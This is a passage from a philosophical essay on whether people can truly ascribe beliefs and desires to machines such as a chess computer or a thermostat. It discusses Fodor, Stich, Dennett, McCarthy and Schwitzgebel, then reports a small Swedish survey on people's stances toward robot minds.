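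According to Fodor's second claim, the core cases are attitudes that occur as episodes in a mental process, where one tokening causes another. He held that these must be explicitly represented, without exception, and his slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The rules that govern the process need not be represented, and some of them can't be. The rule behind step 3 of Ruth's reasoning is not one of the sentences in her belief box, and if it were, she would need another rule to apply it. Fodor says that a computer whose rules were all merely written down inside it would be like a blackboard, and nothing would happen when someone switched it on.

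On Fodor's theory, the chess program has to represent the positions on the board, because its computations operate on them. It has to represent "get the queen out early" only if consulting that instruction is one of the steps it takes. Behaviour that fits a rule doesn't show that the rule is represented, since planets follow Kepler's laws without representing them.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is false, but it implies that the designer's remark, which sounds like an explanation, ascribes a thought that never caused a move. Someone outside the machine also can't tell which of her own ascriptions are core cases. When the chess player says that the knight went back because the machine wants to protect its queen, the machine may have represented the loss of the queen and moved the knight to avoid it, or the retreat may have been a by-product of preferences about something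 else.

Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, argues that such remarks can explain behaviour without naming an inner cause. He reads the designer's remark as ascribing a *tacit desire*. Roughly, a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of producing that outcome and no internal state has the function of triggering the trait to produce it. For example, some fungi close a loop around a roundworm that touches them, and Chandler says such a fungus wants to kill the worm.

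Chandler's account fits the fungus better than the chess program. He assumes that the programmers designed the program to bring its queen out early, but the rival designer was pointing out a weakness, and Cummins suggests that the early queen is a side effect of two other preferences. If nobody designed the program to bring its queen out early, doing so isn't one of its functions, and Chandler's definition no longer implies that the program wants to do it.

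### Beliefs that nobody has tokened

Most people believe that zebras do not wear coats in the wild, though hardly any of them have ever had that thought. If a belief requires a tokening, they didn't believe it until someone brought it up, which seems wrong.

Fodor answered by treating such beliefs as dispositions. Having one requires only a disposition to token the representation, though a belief that is active now requires an actual tokening. People who are asked whether zebras wear coats in the wild will token the right representation and say no. The chess program, by contrast, has no tendency to produce a representation of its policy about queens, however long it plays.

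Fodor suggested that a person's dispositional beliefs are the *closure* of her active beliefs under the principles of inference that she explicitly accepts. The closure is everything she could infer from those beliefs by applying the principles repeatedly. For example, someone who believes that zebras are wild animals, that wild animals don't wear clothes and that coats are clothes can infer in a couple of steps that zebras don't wear coats.

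This definition counts too many things as beliefs. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and the usual rules of logic would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those no mathematician has proved. Someone with two contradictory beliefs would believe everything, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

It may also exclude the belief that zebras don't wear coats. Few people have ever had the thought that wild animals don't wear clothes, so that premise needs explaining as much as the conclusion does. A person may instead picture a herd of zebras and notice that none of them wear coats, or reason that she would have heard about it if they did. Neither method looks much like applying a principle that she explicitly accepts.

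Fodor could be relaxed about the definition because he thought that only active states cause anything, and merely dispositional beliefs don't. Cases are harder for him when a belief that nobody has tokened seems to explain what someone does. For example, a tourist on safari might see a zebra in a raincoat and gasp, and a friend might explain that she gasped because she believed that zebras don't wear coats. If the friend is right about the cause, Fodor has to say that the tourist tokened the belief just before she gasped, perhaps unconsciously. If she didn't token it, something else caused the gasp, such as a mismatch between the animal and her stored picture of a zebra, and the friend's explanation is not literally true.

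Neither answer is absurd, and psychologists could look for evidence to decide between them. But the example shows that many everyday explanations might be derivative. The representational theory could be true even if people often fail to name a cause when they talk about each other's beliefs.

### A definition or a hypothesis?

Fodor's theory supports step 1 of the argument, the mechanism condition, only if it is an account of what belief is. On that reading, a machine without the right tokenings has no beliefs, which gives a strong form of step 1. If the theory is instead a hypothesis about how human beliefs cause behaviour, a machine that works differently might still have beliefs.

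Some of Fodor's wording suggests an account of what belief is. He presents his first claim as being about the nature of propositional attitudes, states it for any organism, and explains it by saying what it is to believe something. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, quotes a similar formula from Fodor's earlier book *The Language of Thought*: "having a propositional attitude is being in some computational relation to an internal representation".

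But the argument of *Psychosemantics* fits the other reading better, because it defends the theory as one would defend an empirical hypothesis rather than a definition. Fodor calls the theory "(more or less) empirical" and says it is quite probably approximately true. His best reason for believing it is that nearly all current research on thinking assumes some version of it, though he says it still needs independently confirmed accounts of particular mental processes.

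What he says about possible counterexamples is more telling. If a thought played a part in a mental process without being explicitly represented, he would conclude that the *theory* was false, and he doesn't suggest denying that it was a thought. He treats the chess machine in the same way. If its computations are not sequences of explicit representations, then "the representational theory of chess playing is simply false of the machine". (He is assuming for the sake of argument that the machine has thoughts.)

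Fodor compares his theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists learned this by experiment, yet many philosophers hold that a liquid with a different composition wouldn't be water, however much it looked and tasted like it. If belief is related to tokening as water is to H₂O, then an empirical discovery could also rule out beliefs in a machine that works differently. Fodor doesn't go that far. He says in a note that he has avoided stating the theory as an identity claim, though readers may do so if they wish. On balance, he treats the theory as an empirical hypothesis about attitudes in general and leaves open whether it would settle what a belief has to be.

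His support for the mechanism condition comes instead from three properties that he takes to be essential to the attitudes, which he lists before introducing the theory. Attitudes are "semantically evaluable", which for a belief means being true or false and for a desire means being fulfilled or frustrated. They also have causal powers, and the generalisations of folk psychology are largely true of them. This list requires internal causes with contents, but it doesn't mention symbols, syntax or a language, so it yields a condition of middling strength. A thermostat fails the condition because hardly any of those generalisations are true of its single state. A machine with no inner sentences could meet it if states of some other kind had all three properties.

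Fodor gives anyone who doubts step 1 little reason to accept the list. He says he is stipulating it, that it seems plausible to him, and that squabbling about intuitions is vulgar. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, accept the stipulation for the sake of argument, but they aren't sure they have any intuitions about the essential properties of beliefs.

Jones and colleagues also ask why beliefs and desires should need scientific support. Comfortable chairs and rewarding friendships exist, though no science includes them among its categories. They answer on Fodor's behalf that people use beliefs and desires to give causal explanations, which are false if no respectable science includes such states. People could still use the words, as they call someone phlegmatic without thinking that he has too much phlegm, but Jones and colleagues think that beliefs in this sense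 would hardly be worth arguing about. A chess player who only wants to describe how her opponent plays might disagree, but she could no longer say "because" in her remark about the knight.

### Does the content do any work?

Stephen Stich argued that even if someone opened the case and found symbols causing other symbols according to their form, as Fodor described, this would not vindicate explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Ruth's five steps depend only on the shapes of the strings, not on what they mean. A psychologist could describe the whole sequence without mentioning rain, and Stich proposed that psychologists should do so.

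On Stich's *syntactic theory of the mind*, scientists map internal states onto abstract strings and explain behaviour by the strings' syntactic properties alone. *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (Aydede, 1998) summarises his further complaint about content. Stich thought that when one person says what another believes, she is really judging how similar the other person is to herself. Such judgements are vague, and they work badly for young children, animals and people from very different cultures. If he is right, they should work badly for unfamiliar machines too.

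Fodor replied that Stich had confused laws with the mechanisms that sustain them. It is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, and genes explain how the law works. The law can hold even though being tall doesn't figure in the genetic explanation. In the same way, the laws of psychology can be about what people believe and want, while the mechanisms that sustain those laws are purely computational. Laws about beliefs and desires also cover people whom a law about one person's strings would miss. Two people may token quite different strings and carry out different steps, yet both will take an umbrella because they want to stay dry.

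Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, objects that people could defend any discredited belief if they were allowed to say that it was true at a different level. For such a defence to work, he requires that the higher level explain something the lower one doesn't, and that what happens at the higher level depend on what happens at the lower one. He argues that Fodor's version meets neither requirement.

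The dependence is the more serious difficulty. Devitt defines a symbol's syntactic properties as those that come solely from its relations to other symbols in the same system. Being about rain is a relation to something outside the system, so it is hard to see how syntax alone could produce it. Hilary Putnam illustrated the problem by imagining a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Ruth's exact double there has the same strings in the same boxes, and therefore the same syntax. But when Ruth thinks that water is wet, her thought is about H₂O, while her double's is about XYZ.

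Fodor granted this, at least for the sake of argument, and introduced a notion of *narrow content* that the two women share. It is a function that takes a context and gives an ordinary content:

- *f*(Earth) = the proposition that H₂O is wet
- *f*(Twin Earth) = the proposition that XYZ is wet

Jones and colleagues point out that this threatens Fodor's list of essential properties. He had said that beliefs must be semantically evaluable, but by his account only the ordinary content is true or false, so states sorted by narrow content seem not to qualify. He could answer that every actual thinker lives in some context, which combines with the narrow content to give her thought a truth value. That seems a fair answer for Ruth, who has only ever lived on Earth, but it means that someone who examined only the inside of her head wouldn't find out what she believes.

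Stich's alternative has its own problem, which is explaining when two people have the same string in their heads. He can't match strings by physical shape, because two brains are unlikely to store a thought in physically identical ways, and he wants to avoid matching them by meaning. That leaves causal role, which Aydede argues brings back the vagueness Stich complained of. A string's effects depend on what else is in the boxes. If Ruth's neighbour thinks that umbrellas attract lightning, his IT IS RAINING has different effects from hers, and someone has to judge whether the two roles are similar enough to count as the same.

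According to Jones and colleagues, by 1991 Stich was no longer sure of one of his premises, that a scientific psychology may use only states fixed by what is in the brain. The dispute leaves content in psychology, but the player still couldn't learn what the chess computer's symbols are about just by knowing its algorithm.

### Beliefs without a language of thought

Fodor had a separate argument that the inner symbols must form a language. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor called this feature of thought *systematicity*. He thought the only good explanation was that thoughts have parts and people can put the same parts together in different ways. People can also think indefinitely many thoughts, as one would expect if they build them from a limited stock of parts.

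Fodor's essay *Why There Still Has to Be a Language of Thought* opens with an imaginary opponent called Aunty, who speaks for the philosophical establishment. She grants that beliefs and desires exist and that there is a fact about what their contents are, but she asks why thought has to involve a *language*. She is right that these are separate questions. A map can show one town north of another without containing any sentences, and anyone who can draw that map can also draw one with the two towns reversed. So some kinds of systematicity don't need sentences, although it is harder to see how a map would represent that it will rain if the wind changes.

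Klempner goes further than Aunty and defends intentional realism while rejecting the language of thought. She takes a belief to be a complicated disposition to behave, much as Dennett does, but unlike him she counts it as a cause of behaviour. She thinks her view is compatible with systematicity. Causation is harder to account for, and she admits that it isn't easy to see how beliefs could cause anything unless one could locate them in the brain. Fodor thought that people who treat mental states as dispositions can't say that Ruth's belief literally made her reach for the umbrella.

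Klempner also reports, relying on Dennett, that Fodor said intentional realism and the language of thought are either both true or both false. Eliminativists seem to agree, since on Klempner's account they reject beliefs because they think beliefs would require something like inner sentences and that there are none. If the two views are independent, the absence of inner sentences doesn't show that there are no beliefs. An engineer who searched the chess computer and found no sentence about protecting the queen would have refuted Fodor's theory for that machine, but she would still have to find out whether some other kind of state represented the danger to the queen and made the computer move the knight back.

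## Theories that let an ascription be true whatever the mechanism

McCarthy thought people could correctly ascribe beliefs to a machine without finding sentences inside it. He wanted a definition of belief that would cover both machines of known structure and machines whose structure people hardly know, and he thought ascription was most useful for the second kind. His definition puts only a loose condition on a machine's internal states. Dennett made belief depend on how well a certain way of predicting behaviour works, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes it depend on what someone is disposed to do, feel and infer. If any of these accounts is right, the same ascription can be true of machines that work in very different ways, and step 1 of the argument is either false or much weaker than it looks.

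### McCarthy's definition

McCarthy represents a machine's beliefs with a predicate, *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. An engineer who knew every state a chess computer can be in could define this predicate by deciding which sentences the computer believes in each state. For example, she might decide that it believes "the queen is under attack" when its memory is in a certain state. But this predicate would fit only that computer, and McCarthy thought it was impossible to define a single predicate that would give the beliefs of any machine in any world.

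He therefore defined belief indirectly, by giving criteria for whether a proposed *B* is good for a particular machine in its world. He called this a *second-order* definition because it applies to predicates such as *B*, and only through them to the machine's states. A good *B* ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not those beliefs are true.

His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. His *B* ascribes one of three beliefs to it, depending on its state: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that it is OK. He also gives it one goal, that the room should be OK. We can then go through the main criteria:

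- A machine's beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs. This hardly matters for the thermostat, which does no reasoning.
- Its beliefs should change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or communication, and not too rapidly. The thermostat's beliefs come from observing the temperature.
- Its beliefs should be as consistent as possible, though McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent ones to machines and people. The thermostat has only one belief at a time, so it has no trouble here.
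- Its behaviour should serve its goals, given what it believes. When the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it sends a message to the furnace.
- If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. The thermostat only gives commands.
- The ascription should be economical. If a smaller set of beliefs accounts for the machine's behaviour and changes of state as well as a larger set that includes it, McCarthy prefers the smaller. So the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and a stone has no beliefs at all.

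McCarthy admits that we gain little by describing a thermostat this way, since we can understand it without doing so. But thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and we can ascribe the same three beliefs to all of them. The description can also help with repairs. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, one hypothesis was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there. Another was that the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both were wrong, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

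The definition falls between behavioural and mechanistic accounts of belief. Because *B* assigns beliefs to internal states, behaviour alone doesn't determine what a machine believes. McCarthy found purely behavioural definitions awkward for much the same reason as Chisholm and Geach did. Still, he didn't require the states to contain sentences. We choose the language of *p* for our own convenience, and the thermostat needn't understand the concept of being too cold. The "right kind" of state in step 1 is any state to which a good *B* assigns the belief.

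So the player's remark about the sealed chess computer could well be true. She can check whether the computer's moves serve the goals she ascribes to it, but not whether its internal states change as its beliefs should.

She might also worry that a different set of beliefs would fit the computer equally well. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Codebreakers guess at the cipher and some of the words until the whole text reads as a plausible message. They never prove that their solution is unique, but two different solutions hardly ever turn up unless the text is very short. Similarly, many combinations of beliefs and desires fit one chess move, but far fewer fit a hundred games. If several good predicates remain, McCarthy credits the machine only with the beliefs that all of them ascribe.

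There are proofs that rival ascriptions exist, but the analogy makes it plausible that they are rare. McCarthy's other reason for thinking them rare is weaker. He thought that if very different ascriptions were often equally good, we would have noticed ambiguities about our acquaintances' beliefs that we couldn't resolve. But people may agree about their acquaintances because they share habits of interpretation.

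### Dennett's patterns

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described two opposing views of belief. In the first, having a belief is like having a virus. It is an objective, internal matter that an observer can often guess correctly from outside, but examining the inside could in principle prove her wrong. In the second, having a belief is like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends partly on the interests of the person asking.

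Dennett thought it was a mistake to choose between them. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well that stance predicts the system's behaviour. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

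To take the stance, an observer first ascribes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly truths that it could have learned from experience and that matter to its interests. False beliefs need a special explanation, for example that someone the system had reason to trust told it something untrue. The observer also ascribes the desires the system ought to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. She then works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

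The predictions are often inexact but still useful. In a typical chess position, Dennett says, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so a player can ignore most of the others even if she can't tell which of the six her opponent will choose. He thought that being a believer is just having behaviour that this strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity. Such a system believes *p* if the most predictive interpretation of it includes the belief that *p*.

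Robert Nozick objected that Dennett's view makes belief depend on the observer's limitations. Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in a human body wouldn't need to treat people as believers. Dennett replied that they could still miss a real pattern in human affairs, however accurate their predictions were. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors, without knowing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

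Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars, with a list of any dots that break it, usually takes fewer. If random noise has changed so many dots that the list is as long as the dot-by-dot copy, the rule saves no bits and the pattern is gone.

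Dennett applied this to a chess computer built in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on (or stays on) if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. This rule is enough to build a working computer out of cells. One could predict the chess computer's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or one could work out White's best move. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less work. For Dennett, a saving like this makes the pattern of beliefs and desires real, even though the grid's rule contains nothing about chess.

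Two short descriptions may be equally good and still disagree. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree and predict her equally well over the years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, Dennett doesn't think this shows that his interpretation was better. Jones had always allowed for some errors, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. There may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was hers.

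In 1981 Dennett had cited McCarthy's cryptogram and called radically different interpretations of people practically negligible. The two positions are compatible, since Brown and Jones agree about most things. But the example makes interpretationism harder to accept, because we expect a question like whether Ella intended to kill herself to have an answer.

### What successful prediction implies about the inside

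Dennett's definition doesn't mention the inside of a system, but he thought it severely limited what the inside could be like. The internal state described as a thermostat's belief that the boiler is on could do an entirely different job if someone connected the device to a water tank or a train. Apart from the thermostat's connection to a boiler, there is little reason to say that the state is about heat.

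Suppose that engineers give the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, and enough geography to infer that the weather is probably cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition requires a more complicated interior and makes the device harder to use for anything else. Eventually it would work in practically only one kind of environment, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about that very room. We can then interpret some of its states as representations because of their role in regulating its behaviour. On his view, an observer can ascribe beliefs once she finds that the intentional stance works, and only afterwards looks for states that she can interpret as representations.

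He didn't think this established Fodor's theory. He considered the pattern in people's behaviour confirmed beyond doubt, but thought it was a separate empirical claim that a matching pattern of sentence-like states in the brain produces it. The best argument he could find for that claim was that small increases in what a system can do tend to require enormous increases in its complexity. Because the brain is finite and fast, it must represent things in a compact way that it can extend to new cases, and human language is our only example of such a system. He thought this was a good reason to investigate the language of thought, but added that every version so far had faced the same enormous growth in complexity.

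By 1991 Dennett preferred another explanation of why beliefs look so definite. He suggested that the underlying process in the brain may be messy, and that people make it look neat when they put it into words, because words are discrete. Fodor, by contrast, expected a neat process whose effects look messy because of noise.

### Schwitzgebel's dispositions

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason in certain ways. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares believing something to being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person gets angry at minor provocations, is slow to cool off after a fight, and so on. Being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this pattern. He calls such a pattern a *dispositional stereotype* and thinks each belief has one.

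His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will go to the fridge if she wants a beer (a behavioural disposition). She will feel surprised if she opens it and finds none (a *phenomenal* disposition, meaning one that concerns conscious experience). She will conclude, if the question comes up, that there is beer in the house (a cognitive disposition). No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, but she has the belief if she fits the stereotype closely enough. Some departures from the stereotype don't count against having the belief. For example, a man who denies having beer because he doesn't want to share it still believes that it is there. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, extends this account to desires, hopes and fears.

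The account works best for people who fit only part of a stereotype. Ellen studied Spanish at school and readily says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses words such as *anarquista* as masculine when she is talking about a man. If someone reminded her of these words, she would withdraw the claim, though they usually don't come to mind. She is quite confident of the claim in some situations and would confidently reject it in others, so it would be misleading to say that she half believes it, as one might half believe that a candidate will win an election.

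Fodor's theory suggests that there is still a fact to discover about whether the sentence is in Ellen's belief box. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there are no further facts about what she really believes. On his view, we can say that she believes it if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but we shouldn't say so if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Spanish. A chess computer that guards its queen in the opening and gives it away carelessly later on might be a similar case, with no hidden answer to whether it really wants to keep its queen.

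Schwitzgebel's reasons for leaving out the mechanism are partly practical. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he argued that cognitive science is too unsettled for philosophers to commit to one kind of inner structure. He would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that someone has when she believes her daughter is at school. He responds to the ignorance in step 5 by choosing a theory of belief that doesn't need the missing information. But he also says he feels no urge to ask what belief *really* is, and that he is offering a useful way to think about it. That is much weaker than claiming an ascription would be true whatever scientists find.

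### Too many believers

If belief requires this little, nearly everything might have some. Dennett considered a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. These attitudes predict its behaviour perfectly. He excluded the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power when we already know that the lectern will do nothing and choose the belief and desire to fit.

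The thermostat is harder to exclude, and neither Dennett nor McCarthy wanted to exclude it. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which a series of increasingly elaborate thermostats starts to have real representations. McCarthy ascribed each mental quality separately, so a thermostat could have a belief about the room without understanding anything, having beliefs about its own beliefs, or being conscious. He didn't think having beliefs depended on complexity, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

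This makes the conclusion less shocking, but also less interesting. If a thermostat has beliefs, we learn little from finding that a chess computer has them in the same sense. The player presumably means more than that when she says the computer wants to protect its queen.

Block's imagined look-up machine, which finds each reply in a stored list, is a more serious problem for McCarthy. Its internal state is its place in the tree of conversations. We could assign to each place the beliefs that Aunt Bertha would have at that point, including that her garden needs rain. These beliefs would be consistent and would change sensibly as the judge typed, and the machine would believe what it asserted. If we instead ascribed to it only beliefs about which sentences the judge had typed, it would not believe its own remark about the garden, and we would have to treat the remark as a lie or deny that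 it was an assertion. McCarthy's criteria therefore seem to favour the first ascription, which most people would reject.

Dennett's definition has the same result, since anyone could predict the machine by treating it as Aunt Bertha. His remarks about complexity give a reason to think that any actual machine we can predict so successfully represents the world compactly, but they don't help with the imaginary one. He could require a believer not to rely on brute storage, as he once suggested to Block for intelligence, but that would be a version of step 1.

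Millhouse (2021) offers a stricter test of whether a physical system has a pattern, based on how hard it is to interpret the system faithfully as having it. In a clear case, a short computer program could do the interpreting. McDermott's original program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband in one entry, which an interpreting program only has to read. For the look-up machine, the interpreting program would apparently have to work out what Aunt Bertha would believe after each possible conversation, which requires something like a model of her. So the test probably counts against the look-up machine, but only because it takes account of how the machine's internal states are organised.

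Schwitzgebel can exclude both devices more easily. A thermostat has almost none of the dispositions in any belief's stereotype. The look-up machine has many of the verbal ones, but presumably it never feels surprised, and it draws no conclusions. Someone who accepts this answer still has to find out whether a machine has experiences and makes inferences, and she may not be able to tell from its behaviour. Schwitzgebel framed his account for human beings, whose experiences and inferences we normally take for granted.

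### What beliefs cause

The other objection is that, on these theories, beliefs don't cause anything. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, notes that Schwitzgebel calls his own account "superficial" because it identifies belief with surface patterns, whereas "deep" accounts identify it with whatever causes those patterns. Salt dissolves in water because it is soluble, but being soluble is just being apt to dissolve in water, and a chemist can explain much better why salt dissolves. This is close to Fodor's complaint that a mere disposition can't have made Ruth take her umbrella.

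Dennett denied that his view leaves beliefs without effects. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the letters will matter less than changing what they mean to readers. He counted any such pattern as a causal power, because an experimenter can vary one thing and see what happens to another.

This shows that we can often predict what people will do from what a sign leads them to believe. Some mechanism inside them must still connect the sign to their walking through the door, and a defender of step 1 will say that this mechanism is the real cause. Dennett could borrow Fodor's reply to Stich, that a different underlying process can make a law about beliefs hold. But Fodor expected to find a separate inner state for each active belief, whereas Dennett allowed that the pattern might be the combined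 effect of many small processes, none of which corresponds to a particular belief.

McCarthy's account gives the player's "because" a more definite meaning. He proposed to call a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. We may not be able to change one intention in the real world and leave everything else as it was, so he judged such claims within an approximate theory, in which one thing can vary while the others stay fixed. He imagines two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that it was the knees. They can do this because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine in detail a world in which the pupil skied better.

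On this account, the machine moved its knight back *because* it wants to protect its queen if, according to the theory that best fits the machine, it would have moved differently without that desire. An engineer who knew the machine's states could also test this by changing the state to which *B* assigns the desire and seeing whether the knight stays where it is. The test might fail, and McCarthy warned that a useful concept such as deliberate action may seem to vanish when examined too closely. He also thought that the chess programs of his day had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, so he might well have doubted that any of them thought it should get its queen out early.

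Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that his opponents have trouble with causes too. If stored representations cause actions, he says, there should be a fact about which of them caused a given action. When Ruth reached for her umbrella, was the cause a representation that it is raining, that it is wet outside, or that it is raining in her street? This is a fair question for Fodor, but it doesn't tell us what the cause is on Schwitzgebel's own view.

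A rival paper, *Against dispositionalism*, takes beliefs to be relations to structured mental representations and identifies these relations by the generalisations that describe how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Schwitzgebel says that talk of belief is useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the others. He takes this tendency as given, but the generalisations could explain it if they hold up. One stored representation that affects speech, action and inference would explain why the dispositions occur together. In an unfamiliar machine they might not occur together, so an observer who has seen only some of its behaviour has a reason to care about the mechanism even if dispositionalism is true.

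## Surveys of what people mean when they say a machine believes something

A defender of step 1 could accuse Dennett, McCarthy and Schwitzgebel of changing the subject. He might argue that when the player says the computer moved its knight because it wants to protect its queen, she means that something inside the computer made it move the knight. A theory that drops this requirement would then not be about what she calls wanting. Fodor also thought that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires carries this commitment, but he stipulated it without evidence. Whether it does is partly a question about how people use words, and researchers who study how people deal with robots have begun to collect some evidence.

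### Saying it and meaning it

People may say that a robot vacuum cleaner thinks there is a wall in front of it without believing that the vacuum has thoughts. So a record of what people say about machines doesn't show which statements they mean literally.

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, complained that researchers tend to confuse four questions:

- Do robots have minds?
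- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing mental states to robots help people predict what they will do?

The answers to these questions can differ. People who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks explain the chase by saying that he is angry with them for stealing his popcorn, though they know that none of the three has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that people predict behaviour better or worse if they think the mental states are real. They also thought researchers had hardly studied the fourth question.

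Asking people directly what mental states a robot has is unreliable, because they may take it as a question about what robots are really like. Someone may describe a robot's behaviour in terms of what it wants, but deny that it has a mind when a researcher asks. The choice of words matters too. When participants in an experiment by Fiala and colleagues could say that a robot either "knew" or "identified" the location of a box, they preferred "identified". They may have thought that robots can't know things, or may just have picked the safer word.

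Thellman and Ziemke recommend asking for predictions instead, with a test that psychologists use on children. The participant and the robot both see a ball in one place. Someone moves the ball while the robot isn't looking, and the participant has to say where the robot will search for it. Thellman and Ziemke say she has to ascribe a false belief to the robot to answer correctly. The test is a good way to study the fourth question, but it doesn't help with the second. A participant could also answer correctly by thinking that the robot's record of the ball's position is out of date, and the test can't show whether she regards that record as a belief.

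Edoardo Datteri, who works on the philosophy of human–robot interaction, thinks the second and third questions are much closer than this. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) reports that he defines attributing a belief to a robot as believing that the robot has it. People can say things they don't mean literally, but it is hard to see how anyone could believe something non-literally. So, on Datteri's definition, the owner of the vacuum cleaner has talked as if it had a thought but hasn't attributed one to it. This is largely a disagreement about the word "attribute", since both sides accept that a person's words don't settle what he thinks is real.

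Datteri uses the term *folk-ontological stance* for a person's view of whether a robot's mental states are real. A realist believes the robot has them, an anti-realist believes it doesn't, and an agnostic has no settled view. He also distinguishes finer varieties. For example, a programmer who says that the chess computer wants to protect its queen may mean only that the program subtracts a large number from its total when it loses the queen. A parent who says the same thing may be playing make-believe with a child.

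### A survey of 66 people

Thellman, Datteri and colleagues tried to measure these stances in a pilot study. They gave a questionnaire in Swedish to a convenience sample of 67 people aged 18 to 60, and dropped one who failed a control question. Participants chose one of three statements about today's robots: that they "have thoughts and intentions", that they "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", or that the participant didn't know. They then chose among similar statements about whether robots, including future ones, *can* have thoughts and intentions.

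| Stance | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | 3 (4.5%) | 12 (18.2%) |
| Agnostic | 16 (24.2%) | 20 (30.3%) |
| Anti-realist | 47 (71.2%) | 34 (51.5%) |

Most participants denied that today's robots have thoughts, but about a quarter neither denied nor affirmed it. A yes-or-no question would have hidden this group, whose position is close to step 4 of the argument, that our ascriptions to the machine are unconfirmed. Some of them mentioned the limits of their knowledge, which fits step 4, but others were unsure what AI might become or what counts as thinking.

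The anti-realists' written explanations are the most relevant to step 1. Many anti-realists said that robots are programmed or follow algorithms, and that they have no biological basis or consciousness. Several said that a robot could simulate thinking, but only through processes fundamentally different from those behind human thinking. These people apparently treat the mechanism as relevant to whether a robot thinks. But lacking biology or consciousness is not a fact about information processing, so their reasons don't clearly support the mechanism condition as step 1 uses it. Some of them might reject a robot that processed information exactly as a person does.

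The drop in anti-realism from 47 people to 34 is statistically significant, but less informative than it looks. The claim that robots *cannot* have thoughts is stronger than the claim that today's robots lack them, so we should expect fewer people to accept it. The wording also differs, since "genuine" appears in the anti-realist statement about today's robots but not in the one about robots in principle. Someone who thinks that robots have thoughts in a loose sense could agree that today's robots lack genuine thoughts but disagree that robots can't have thoughts at all.

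Thellman and colleagues also tried to find out whether people believe these statements or merely *accept* them. To accept a statement is to treat it as true for some purpose, as a defence lawyer may treat her client as innocent. The researchers expected beliefs to resist revision more than acceptances do, so they asked participants to consider 15 claims, such as that thinking requires a nervous system, and then to choose again about robots in principle. Of the 66 participants, 60 kept their original stance. This fits the idea that the stances are beliefs, but the researchers acknowledge that 15 general claims may not give people much reason to change their minds.

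One of the claims was "I know that other people think", which is directly relevant to step 6. Thellman and colleagues used these claims only to prompt reflection and didn't report how many people agreed with them. They also asked about thoughts and intentions, not beliefs and desires, and their sample was small, mostly young and entirely Swedish-speaking. The results give a first idea of the range of opinion, but not reliable percentages for people in general.

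### How people explain what robots do

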